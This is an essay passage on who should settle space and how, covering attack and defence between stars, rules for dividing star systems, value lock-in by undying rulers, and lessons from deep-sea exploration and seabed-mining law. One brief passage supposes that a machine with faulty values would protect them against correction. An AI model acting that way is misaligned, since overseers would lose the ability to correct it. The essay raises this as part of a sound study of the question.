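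Invasion ships are the least promising weapon because they have to slow down in full view of the defenders. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) adds that they must carry their own braking fuel, which the attacker also has to accelerate. If braking takes nine kilograms of fuel for every kilogram of ship, the attacker must launch ten kilograms to deliver one.

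The argument is weaker between stars, where MacAskill needs it to hold, because neighbouring stars are much closer together than neighbouring galaxies. A projectile fired from 4.2 light-years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light gives less than six months' warning. Lasers are also more useful at this range because the target's position is easier to predict. An attacker in a neighbouring galaxy might have to predict a habitat's position five million years ahead. If we ignore gravity, a habitat that moves off its expected path at a kilometre a second will be about 17 light-years from that path by then. An attacker at the nearest star has to predict only 8.4 years ahead, and in that time the habitat strays less than twice the distance from Earth to the Sun.

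Wiblin's defender has also spread its people among billions of moving habitats, which a young colony could not do. Commenters on the video object that a civilisation with a billion years' head start might win by sheer numbers, and that the analysis assumes no weapons or engines beyond those we can already imagine. Jordan Stone expects attackers to win between stars, but nobody really knows. The writer Holden Karnofsky, commenting on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that a moderate defensive advantage could be enough if it made rivals prefer settling empty space to attacking each other. That would keep the peace only while there was empty space left.

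### Who would get the stars

If the first division of star systems lasts, it matters a great deal how people make it. Suppose three groups have 1,000 star systems to divide. The Launchers own most of the fast ships, the Bankers have most of the money, and the Villagers make up most of the population.

| Rule | What decides | Launchers | Bankers | Villagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival | Ships | 700 | 200 | 100 |
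| Auction | Money | 300 | 600 | 100 |
| Equal share for each person | Numbers | 100 | 100 | 800 |

The groups could trade afterwards, but under the first two rules the Villagers would have little to offer. An auction would be fairer if everyone shared the proceeds. However, the money might be gone in a generation, while many stars will shine for billions of years.

People would have trouble agreeing on a rule for allocating star systems, and the rule needn't give everyone an equal share. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill asks whether future generations and digital people should get a share, how many systems should be nature reserves, and whether owners could create beings who suffer terribly. He has no firm answers and admits that even a carefully chosen rule could be bad. The advantage of an agreed rule is that it can reserve some systems for people who don't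 exist yet, whereas first arrival and an ordinary auction give every system to those who exist at the time.

MacAskill thinks the world will quite likely end up with "seizers keepers", in which whoever grabs a system first keeps it, and that this could waste nearly all of the future's potential value. Launch capacity is already concentrated. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), SpaceX launches nearly 80 per cent of all payload. A November podcast from Forethought (2026) discusses why the American share of launch capacity might reach about 99 per cent once SpaceX's Starship is in service, and whether America could then lock its rivals out of space.

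Whoever leads in launches from Earth is still far from controlling other star systems, but that might change quickly. MacAskill estimates that within minutes or hours the Sun emits enough energy to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. Whoever first captured a large part of the Sun's output could therefore claim many star systems before anyone else was ready.

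Giving each system to whoever arrives first is also the rule that most disadvantages slow expansion. Within the Milky Way, a slower crew loses little if the systems are still empty when it arrives, but it loses them permanently if faster machines have already claimed and fortified them. Under this rule, a group that insisted on human direction might end up controlling very few systems.

### What the ban on appropriation covers

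The Outer Space Treaty already rules out first arrival as a basis for national ownership. Article II bars nations from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. If Americans landed on Mars first and lived there for fifty years, the ground under their town still wouldn't belong to the United States, though the buildings could belong to whoever put them there.

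The article doesn't mention companies, but many lawyers think it covers them too, since a company's title to land is worth little unless some state upholds it. Ownership of minerals is more contested. American law lets companies own what they extract, much as a fishing crew owns its catch without owning the sea. MacAskill describes the American position as very permissive and says it remains unclear which private uses of space would break the treaty.

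The treaty restricts who can own a star system but provides no way to decide who may use it. A state can also withdraw on a year's notice. If defence is as easy as MacAskill supposes, nobody could remove a group once it had settled, so it would have little need for legal title. The ban would be most useful before anyone had settled, as a starting point for an agreed rule.

### Noticing a moral mistake

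Both mechanisms would preserve whatever values the first settlers happened to have, which is the basis of an argument for human direction:

1. Whoever expands first will probably be wrong about something morally important.
2. People can notice moral mistakes and correct them.
3. Machines launched with fixed aims will repeat the mistakes wherever they go.
4. So a human-directed expansion is more likely to turn out well.

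Suppose the founders are certain that digital minds can't suffer, and send out self-replicating probes that use billions of these minds as labour. A century later, people on Earth discover that the minds have been suffering. If the probes can't accept new instructions, they will go on creating suffering minds at each star they reach. Settlers who governed themselves could at least hear the evidence and free the minds.

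The first premise is hard to dispute, given how many past societies were confident about practices that now seem monstrous. In a February interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill says that any single actor probably has the wrong moral outlook and would probably still have it after reflection. The second premise is only that people *can* correct their mistakes. People often don't correct mistakes they profit from, and settlers who depended on the digital workers might find reasons to doubt the evidence.

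The third premise is true of machines with fixed aims, but machines needn't have them. The spacecraft in MacAskill's essay on path-dependence would build an industrial base at their destination and then a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. Machines like these could claim a star system and leave it almost untouched while people decided what to do with it. They would arrive as fast as any other machines, and the decision would stay open, though it would belong to whoever was sending the instructions.

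### Rulers who never retire

The opposite argument starts from the same premise, that the first to expand will probably be wrong about something important. Its second premise is that human rulers may soon be able to keep their mistakes in place for as long as they like.

Death has limited what any ruler could do. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth I soon outlawed the Mass. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside intervention, such a regime could last indefinitely. Medicine that stopped ageing would also remove this limit.

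A long-lived ruler can secure power for ever in stages. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for another twenty, then for another forty, and so on. Ten such stages add up to more than 10,000 years. But this works only if each stage is safer than the one before. If the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing power at every stage, he has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten. If the risk halves each time, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent, he has about an 81 per cent chance of getting through every stage, however many there are.

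Such rulers may also be worse than average people at noticing their mistakes. MacAskill expects those who win absolute power to be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Even a decent ruler would hear fewer objections, because subordinates learn not to argue. MacAskill prefers to see power divided, for example among a coalition of democracies building advanced AI together. If each of five countries independently had a 30 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 400. The risks wouldn't really be independent, since the same technology would tempt all five governments, but dividing power would still give some protection.

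Human correction has also depended on things that people may give up. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works in the same way. If so, people who never died, or who designed their children to agree with them, would lose much of their ability to correct themselves while remaining entirely human. (An immortal would also have more time to learn from experience, so the effect might not be wholly bad.)

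A dictator's empire would count as human-directed expansion, because a person set its aims and could change them. This case made MacAskill unhappy with the term "lock-in". The power to change course does little for the people who have to live with a mistake if nobody ever uses it.

### Being human and being open to correction

The two arguments agree on more than they seem to. Each of them fears a mistake that nobody will put right, and they differ only about whether people or machines are more likely to make it permanent. Sorting the cases by who decides and by whether anyone can correct the decisions gives four possibilities:

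| | Open to correction | Closed to correction |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | A robot-built town with free elections | An undying ruler with obedient machines |
| Machines decide | An AI civilisation whose members argue and change their laws | Probes whose aims nobody can change |

If the aim is to avoid permanent moral error, the left-hand column looks better than the right, and the difference between the rows matters less. For example, a conscious AI civilisation that debated its treatment of digital workers might free them sooner than a human town that lived off their labour.

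Openness could even be easier to build into a machine than correct values. MacAskill thinks a machine with a somewhat faulty way of thinking about morality might gradually correct itself and reach the right view, whereas one with somewhat faulty values will probably protect them. Engineers would then have much more room for error, but they would still need a way to tell correction from drift. If a machine concludes after a thousand years of reflection that human settlements are a poor use of asteroids, it may have discovered something or it may have broken down, and observers might be unable to tell which.

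People have the same difficulty in judging their descendants, but they have more evidence about how human moral thinking succeeds and fails than about how a new kind of mind's moral thinking would. That is a reasonable instrumental reason to prefer human direction for now, though it would weaken as people gained experience of machines that reason well about ethics.

Openness is not always good either. A constitution that anyone can amend allows a majority to bring slavery back. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default but allows that some kinds, such as protections for human rights, could be good. A sensible arrangement might fix a few rules that protect people's ability to object and leave nearly everything else open.

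MacAskill calls such an arrangement "viatopia", which he defines in another Forethought essay as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a nearly ideal future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. According to a passage quoted in *Why viatopia is important*, such a society would probably have very little existential risk, many moral outlooks, many futures still possible, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. None of these features requires every decision-maker to be human.

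### When waiting is better

If the first settlers are likely to be wrong, people might do better to think for longer before anyone leaves. Let *p* be the chance that their values improve during the wait and *g* the gain if they do. Let *q* be the chance that things get worse and *l* the loss if they do. Finally, let *c* be the cost of the delay itself. Waiting is better when

*p* × *g* > *q* × *l* + *c*.

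Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 points, and expanding now would lead to one worth 50. Waiting a thousand years might raise that value by 20 points or lower it by 30. By Bostrom's reckoning, the delay itself would reduce the future's value by at most a millionth, or 0.0001 points.

| | Chance of improvement | Expected gain | Chance of decline | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
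| Hopeful | 40% | 8 points | 10% | 3 points | Wait |
| Gloomy | 20% | 4 points | 30% | 9 points | Go now |

The loss from delay is too small to affect either result. A 1 per cent chance of extinction from natural causes during the wait would subtract another half a point, which wouldn't change the results either, though a large enough risk of extinction from weapons or AI would. With these gains and losses, waiting is better if improvement is more than one and a half times as likely as decline. The choice should therefore depend on what we expect people to do with the thousand years. Free debate among equals would raise *p*, and a dictatorship that formed during the wait would raise *q*.

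The calculation assumes that everyone waits. Suppose instead that the hopeful group waits alone, that a rival has a 60 per cent chance of claiming the stars in the meantime, and that the rival's future would be worth 10 points less than the group's own. That adds 6 points to *c*, bringing it to 9, which is more than the expected gain of 8. The expected gain would also fall below 8, because the group could use what it had learned only if the rival held back. A group with these hopes should therefore wait if it can get a binding agreement, but may have to go at once if it can't.

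### Bans, triggers and rules that expire

MacAskill would like to delay large-scale settlement and the extraction of space resources, although he thinks the world probably won't agree to it. Governments could ban some uses or require international approval for them. They could also agree now on limits that would take effect later, for example once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New space laws could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. He suspects that such a rule would meet little resistance today, because hardly anyone expects to travel that far.

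MacAskill also proposes that important new laws and institutions should end after a fixed period unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements opened five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped to persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. For a society of fast digital minds, he suggests measuring the period by the amount of computing done, since they might do thousands of years' worth of thinking in twenty calendar years.

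Expiry dates work well for prohibitions, but not for permissions to do something irreversible. If a twenty-year ban on leaving the solar system turns out to be foolish, people can let it lapse and will have lost very little. But when a twenty-year permission to leave ends, the ships that left won't come back. Settlers whom nobody can dislodge would have no reason to give up their star systems just because the agreement granting those systems had expired.

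Somebody also has to enforce the ban, which Hanson sees as the main danger in MacAskill's programme. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that a central power strong enough to stop countries from competing while humanity reflects could also lock in its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. MacAskill has acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Requiring permission to leave the solar system would take far less power than supervising everyone's moral development, so Hanson's objection counts more against the more ambitious schemes.

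### Hanson's doubt that lock-in is near

Hanson also doubts that anyone will lock in the future soon. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), he points out that repression is expensive, since a regime has to pay for spies and censors and loses the benefits of open discussion. Karnofsky had imagined a government that rules digital people and resets their whole world whenever a forbidden change begins. Hanson replies that digital people would be doing most of the economy's work, and that workers restored from an old copy wouldn't know how to use the latest equipment. Societies that avoided these losses would outcompete those that didn't.

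Hanson also thinks immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, and their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but programmers have to keep rewriting it or it stops working. He thinks talk of "for ever" is out of place because even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years.

He grants two exceptions, a world government and a situation in which defence takes so much less effort and resources than attack that a local regime can ignore its competitors. In the exchange on his blog, he tells Karnofsky that anyone who predicts lock-in soon has to show why one of these is likely. Karnofsky answers that several weaker conditions could combine. Defence might be fairly easy, the number of powers might be small, and a society might be able to lock in some things without becoming much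 less competitive. Regimes with very different ideologies have competed with each other in modern times, so an official religion, for example, might put a society at almost no disadvantage.

Karnofsky also describes how competition between societies could end. The first country to automate research might gain a lead worth centuries of progress, or the great powers might divide the galaxy by treaty. If competition continues, he thinks it could also make the future predictable, by filling the galaxy with whoever works hardest and fights best. Hanson's competitive world would then avoid a dictator's lock-in but leave little room for moral choice.

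Hanson's second exception closely resembles the case that worries MacAskill. If star systems are easy to defend, competition will stop protecting their inhabitants once settlers are established. If galaxies are also easy to defend, even the aliens may be unable to disturb whoever is there. Both men could accept this and still disagree about when anyone will be able to settle other stars. MacAskill thinks AI could make settlement possible surprisingly soon, perhaps with only a few years between people realising this and the first departures. If Hanson is right and lock-in is centuries away, a twenty-year ban on leaving the solar system would have almost no downside, because nobody would have left in that time anyway.

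## Which arguments carry over to the deep ocean

People and machines have worked together in the deep ocean since the 1960s, while there is not yet a settlement on another world to observe. The deep ocean is dark, has no breathable air and would kill an unprotected person, but it is only a few kilometres away. If presence, achievement or survival is a reason to send people to Mars, it may also be a reason to send them to the seabed. If it applies only to Mars, it must depend on a feature of space that the ocean lacks.

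### Three ways to reach the seabed

Crewed submersibles carry people in a hull that keeps the air at surface pressure. The best known is Alvin, which the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts has operated since 1964. It can take a pilot and two scientists down to 6,500 metres, deep enough to reach about 99 per cent of the ocean floor, according to *Robot prepares to explore 11km under the sea* (Case, 2026). Dives last up to twelve hours, according to WHOI's *Dive with Alvin*.

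A remotely operated vehicle is connected by cable to a ship, where people steer it by watching its cameras. Woods Hole has one called Jason. In 1988, the engineer David Mindell joined the laboratory that ran it. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell 2015), an excerpt from his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, compares Jason to a telescope. Jason had so little autonomy that it needed a computer on the ship even to keep a constant depth.

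An autonomous vehicle has no cable and carries out a planned task by itself. Woods Hole and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced one called Deep Venture on 20 November. It weighs about 250 kilograms and can dive to 11,000 metres. Case reports that in June it photographed the seabed about 6,000 metres down near Bermuda so that Alvin's crew could decide where to look.

Radio waves hardly travel through seawater, so vehicles without a cable communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. A message to a robot 4,000 metres down takes 2.7 seconds, twice as long as one to the Moon. A cable removes that delay, but nobody can remove the delay to a robot on Mars. Ocean engineers can also get their machines back. Klesh, a NASA engineer who has dived in Alvin, points out in *From deep space to the deep sea* that nobody can reach out and reset a spacecraft.

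Both kinds of uncrewed vehicle resemble small supervised outposts. People choose what to study, and even an autonomous vehicle gets new instructions when it returns to the ship.

### Whether scientists need to go

The marine geologist Robert Ballard turned against crewed dives during a famous one in 1977, when he and two other scientists took the submersible Alvin to hot springs on the seabed near the Galápagos Islands. Animals were living there without sunlight. Ballard noticed that a colleague was looking at the video monitor, and the colleague said the picture was better than the view out of the window. According to *The Last Dive* (Dokoupil, 2013), Ballard concluded that there was "no benefit to having a human body down there", and in 1981 he began promoting "telepresence", exploration by live video from robots.

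The practical case for crewless vehicles is strong. A twelve-hour dive with a cabled vehicle cost about a tenth as much as one in the crewed submersible Alvin, according to KQED's *From Alvin to Robots*, a report from around 2012. A report from the National Academies adds that cabled vehicles spend more of a cruise on the seafloor, since they needn't come up every day. They are also safer. KQED describes how Alvin got stuck on the bottom in 1991 after scooping up 500 pounds of mud without anyone noticing. Its pilot, the ocean scientist Cindy Van Dover, freed it by dropping steel weights for about an hour. In 2023, all five people aboard the tourist submersible Titan died. *Titan submersible disaster underscores dangers of deep-sea exploration* (Mahmoudian, 2023) cites their deaths in making the case for crewless vehicles.

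Other scientists still want to visit the deep ocean themselves. Bruce Robison, whose institute works almost entirely with robots, told Dokoupil that the robots' view is like looking through a pipe. Chris German of Woods Hole called the human mind the best scientific sensor, and the only one that sees in three dimensions. Better cameras could fix much of this. People on site might still be better at noticing things nobody planned to look for, but a dozen specialists watching a live feed may notice more than two scientists at small windows.

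Mindell thinks telepresence worked because of the crowd. Ten or twenty people could squeeze in behind the pilot in the control room for the robot Jason, and argue and speculate about what they saw. If someone bumped his chair, he would think for a moment that the robot had hit a rock. Mindell says crewed submarines could never match this shared experience.

*Science* ran the headline "Deep-sea debate pits Alvin against Jason" as early as 1993. Southern Fried Science's *Bring the trench to the bench* calls the supposed split between two camps a "canard", because most deep-sea scientists use whichever tool is available and affordable. Deep Venture's work as a scout for Alvin supports that view and fits Mindell's argument, as the blogger Quional summarises it, that technology doesn't progress neatly from direct control to remote control and then to full autonomy. But Alvin's survival doesn't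 show that science needs it. By Dokoupil's account, the United States once had a collection of public submarines and undersea laboratories, and let most of it go.

Van Dover's best point is that the public cares more when a person makes the trip. She told KQED that robots had reached the deepest point in the ocean before Cameron, and few people outside science noticed. Cameron was only the third person to get there, but she said everyone was excited because "he was there". Cameron adds in *James Cameron Responds to Robert Ballard on Deep-Sea Exploration* that no child ever dreamed of growing up to be a robot.

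The aftermath of Cameron's dive is evidence against the view that such excitement pays for exploration. A year later, Dokoupil found Cameron's submersible in a workshop with no money for its next phase, and two rival projects had stalled. The government had cut the funding for Hawaii's research submarines in the same month that Cameron reached the bottom.

### Sixty years of undersea houses

People have also tried living on the seabed. Jacques Cousteau's Conshelf and the US Navy's Sealab were the pioneers.

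| Habitat | Place and date | Depth | People at a time | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conshelf I | Off Marseille, 1962 | 10 m | 2 | 1 week |
| Conshelf II | Red Sea, 1963 | 10 m, plus a cabin at nearly 30 m | 5, plus 2 in the cabin | About a month, and a week in the cabin |
| Sealab I | Off Bermuda, 1964 | 59 m | 4 | 11 days |
| Sealab II | Off California, 1965 | 62 m | About 10 | About 15 days for most, 30 for one man |
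| Conshelf III | Off the French Riviera, 1965 | 100 m | 6 | About 3 weeks |
| Tektite I | US Virgin Islands, 1969 | 15 m | 4 | Nearly 2 months |
| Aquarius | Off Florida, 1993–2024 | 19 m | 6 | Usually about 10 days |
| Vanguard | Off Florida, installed in 2026 | 17 m | 4 | 5 to 7 days planned |

Dokoupil puts the worldwide total at about 50 habitats. They made long working days possible through saturation diving, in which a diver's body absorbs gas under pressure until it can take up no more. After that, she can stay for weeks without lengthening her decompression, which takes roughly a day for every 30 metres of depth, plus another day.

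Vanguard, a habitat built by the company DEEP, uses the same technique. Cockerill (2026), in *A Human Habitat at The Bottom of The Ocean Is Now Operational*, describes a floating buoy that supplies the crew with air, power and communications. Despite that title, DEEP was still testing the habitat in July and nobody was living there yet. According to New Atlas' *Habitable underwater pod blows open new world of subsea exploration*, the first crews were expected later in the year. La República's *EE. UU. vuelve a llevar humanos al fondo del mar* (2026) reports that the habitat will stay for five years, and that its developers think a crew could do about a month of ordinary divers' work in under a week. DEEP's planned successor, Sentinel, would hold larger crews for longer and might go below 200 metres. China has announced a laboratory about 2,000 metres down in the South China Sea, where six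 people could spend up to a month.

None of these habitats grew into a settlement. Accidents and tight budgets ended some of them. The Navy abandoned Sealab after a diver, Berry Cannon, died in 1969 while trying to repair a leak in Sealab III, 185 metres down. Offshore oil companies kept using saturation diving, but their divers live in pressurised chambers on a ship instead of on the seabed, and ride down to work in a bell. Robots then took over many of the divers' jobs.

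The habitats also depended on the surface for nearly everything. Vanguard sends up its waste for treatment. All the habitats in the table stood in shallow water. In the open sea, divers exposed to the water's pressure have reached a little over 500 metres, so residents of the deep ocean would have to live in sealed hulls, as they would on the Moon.

The main reason people haven't settled the seabed, though, is probably that nobody needed to live there. Biologists can study a reef and then go home, and companies can extract oil without anyone living there. Cheap transport to Mars wouldn't make people settle there either, unless they had a reason to stay. Enthusiasts can reply that space offers reasons the seabed never did, such as a second home for humanity, but their case then depends much more on the survival argument.

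### What a dive can add

The argument from presence carries over almost unchanged. In WHOI's *A tale of two vehicles*, a scientist describes studying shipwrecks in the Labrador Sea with both a cabled robot and Alvin on the same cruise. She could replay the robot's video and discuss it with a roomful of colleagues. In Alvin, she felt the current push the hull and the cold come through the titanium, and she calls seeing the seafloor with her own eyes "a powerful, even life-altering experience". In WHOI's *Interview with First-time Alvin Divers*, one diver says the view from the window was almost the same as in the pictures he had studied, but the experience was different because he could sense how close he was to the corals.

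Cabled vehicles send live pictures without a noticeable delay, so the delay that spoils telepresence on Mars can't explain the difference described in these reports. A good stereo headset might supply the sense of size and closeness, but not the cold or the knowledge that miles of water lay overhead. Still, these reports come from a few people who wanted to dive, and Ballard's colleague preferred the monitor.

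The value of being there in person is a stronger reason to visit the deep ocean than to settle it, as it is with space. The deep ocean offers no view of the whole Earth, so anyone who values space travel mainly for that view has no similar reason to dive.

The argument from achievement also carries over. Jacques Piccard and Don Walsh reached the ocean's deepest point in 1960, and their feat would have been no smaller if a robot had got there the week before. Jason's pilots deserve some credit too, because steering a vehicle at the end of a long cable takes great skill. A town 4,000 metres down would be an extraordinary engineering achievement, because its walls would have to withstand about 400 times the air pressure at sea level, whereas a habitat on the Moon only has to hold its own air in. But people have already reached the ocean's deepest point, and its other firsts will run out sooner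 than the solar system's.

### Help within reach

If machines governed a sealed town on the seabed, its residents and their children would have the same complaint as people in the managed town on Mars.

People on the seabed could leave, and others could come to help, whereas a settler on Mars might wait two years for a ship home. Vanguard has a base on the nearby shore in case its crews need evacuating, and the base will house emergency pressure treatment, according to Divernet's *DEEP selects Tennessee Reef in Florida Keys National Marine Sanctuary*. Divers at Vanguard's depth need a night to decompress before they surface. Residents of a deeper town that kept its air at surface pressure would not need to decompress and could leave as soon as a submarine arrived.

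Being able to leave easily weakens the case for insisting on self-government but doesn't remove it. Some fishing crews are held in forced labour a few days from port because their employers keep their passports and no inspector comes. Conditions in an undersea company town could be as bad. A nearby government protects the residents only if it has jurisdiction and chooses to use it.

### Too close to be a lifeboat

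Undersea towns would do less for human survival than towns on Mars, because most disasters that ruined the land would also reach the sea. Suppose, as before, that Earth faces a 10 per cent chance of ruin in a century. If nine tenths of that risk comes from disasters that would also destroy an undersea town, the town can't lower the chance of losing everyone below 9 per cent. A Martian town that shared only half the risk could lower it to close to 5 per cent.

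Even so, an undersea refuge might be worth having. Water blocks radiation, and a town that already grew its food under lamps could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid strike. It would cost far less than a town on Mars, and its people could resettle the land without a spacecraft. But a well-stocked bunker has most of the same advantages, and a habitat like Vanguard could not serve as a refuge because its crew would need rescuing as soon as the buoy failed.

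The argument from scale mostly doesn't carry over. The sea covers about 2.4 times as much of the planet as the land does, so if people lived on the seabed as densely as they now live on land, it would hold about 20 billion of them. Someone who accepts the total view should care about those people, but their number is tiny compared with how many could live across billions of galaxies. Delay also doesn't put any of the seabed permanently out of reach, so there is no penalty for waiting until people can go themselves.

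Permanent lock-in is just as hard to imagine, because a navy could reach any undersea town within weeks and cut its supplies.

Some damage would last, though. Mining companies want metal-rich lumps called nodules, which take millions of years to form, so a field that machines strip this century won't grow back on any human timescale. The animals that live on and around the nodules may not return either. Later generations couldn't undo this mistake, but it wouldn't lock in the whole long-run future.

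### The common heritage of mankind

In 1967, the year of the Outer Space Treaty, Malta's ambassador Arvid Pardo urged the United Nations to treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, adopted the idea. No state may claim the seabed beyond national waters, and mining there must benefit humanity as a whole. The Outer Space Treaty also forbids national claims, but the convention goes further by creating the International Seabed Authority to decide who may mine.

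That makes the seabed a test of the kind of agreed rule MacAskill would like for the stars, and the results so far are discouraging. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, but it has no rules for commercial mining. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that the Authority's members still disagreed in the spring about how to share the benefits, who is liable for harm and how to compensate for environmental damage. This summer's session also ended without a settlement. More than 45 countries now want a moratorium until scientists understand the effects, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

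The United States never joined the convention. It relies on its own 1980 law, and as of February it had never issued a permit for commercial mining under that law, according to Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*. In January the responsible agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), began letting companies apply to explore and to mine at the same time. The Metals Company applied the next day for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. Part of that area overlaps with areas the company's subsidiaries hold under contracts with the Authority, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

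There is still no commercial permit. NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the application, which would mean that the company has the money, the technology and an acceptable plan. The Metals Company expects the permit itself before its collection system is ready in late 2027, according to *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). The government has also started leasing the seabed in America's own waters. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for the first exploration leases, which cover 31.5 million acres.

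The United States may still have some duties even if it stays out of the convention. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary international law still obliges it to prevent pollution and to assess the environmental effects of mining in advance. Sediment clouds from one state's mining drift across licence boundaries and affect other states' seabed. Someone would still have to enforce those duties, but other governments can at least send ships to measure the damage as it happens, which they could not do around another star.

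### Mining with nobody there

The Metals Company plans to mine the seabed with machines. A collector would drive along the bottom gathering nodules, and a pipe would lift them to a ship. The company eventually wants to collect 12 million tonnes a year. A car buyer whose battery contains the cobalt will benefit as much as if a miner had picked it up by hand, and hardly anyone thinks sending miners would improve the project. If metals were the only reason to expand into space, a supervised outpost would be enough there too.

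People are in charge of this industry at every stage, but human direction doesn't ensure that the benefits go to everyone with a stake in the seabed. Frank Murphy, a delegate from French Polynesia, told Grist in *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* that Indigenous representatives had added protections to the draft rules but "have no vote" on them. They could lose everything they had gained, as they had once before.

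Remote supervision also has limits when the operator controls the information. At a conference this autumn, Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, said that "out of sight should never mean beyond oversight". But *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, by the pro-mining commentator van Dyke, reports that Noble also acknowledged that remote monitoring can't work unless regulators and contractors cooperate. He wants the monitoring data made public so that independent scientists can check it. A regulator could also put its own instruments on the seabed, 4,000 metres down, which would be much easier than putting them on an asteroid.
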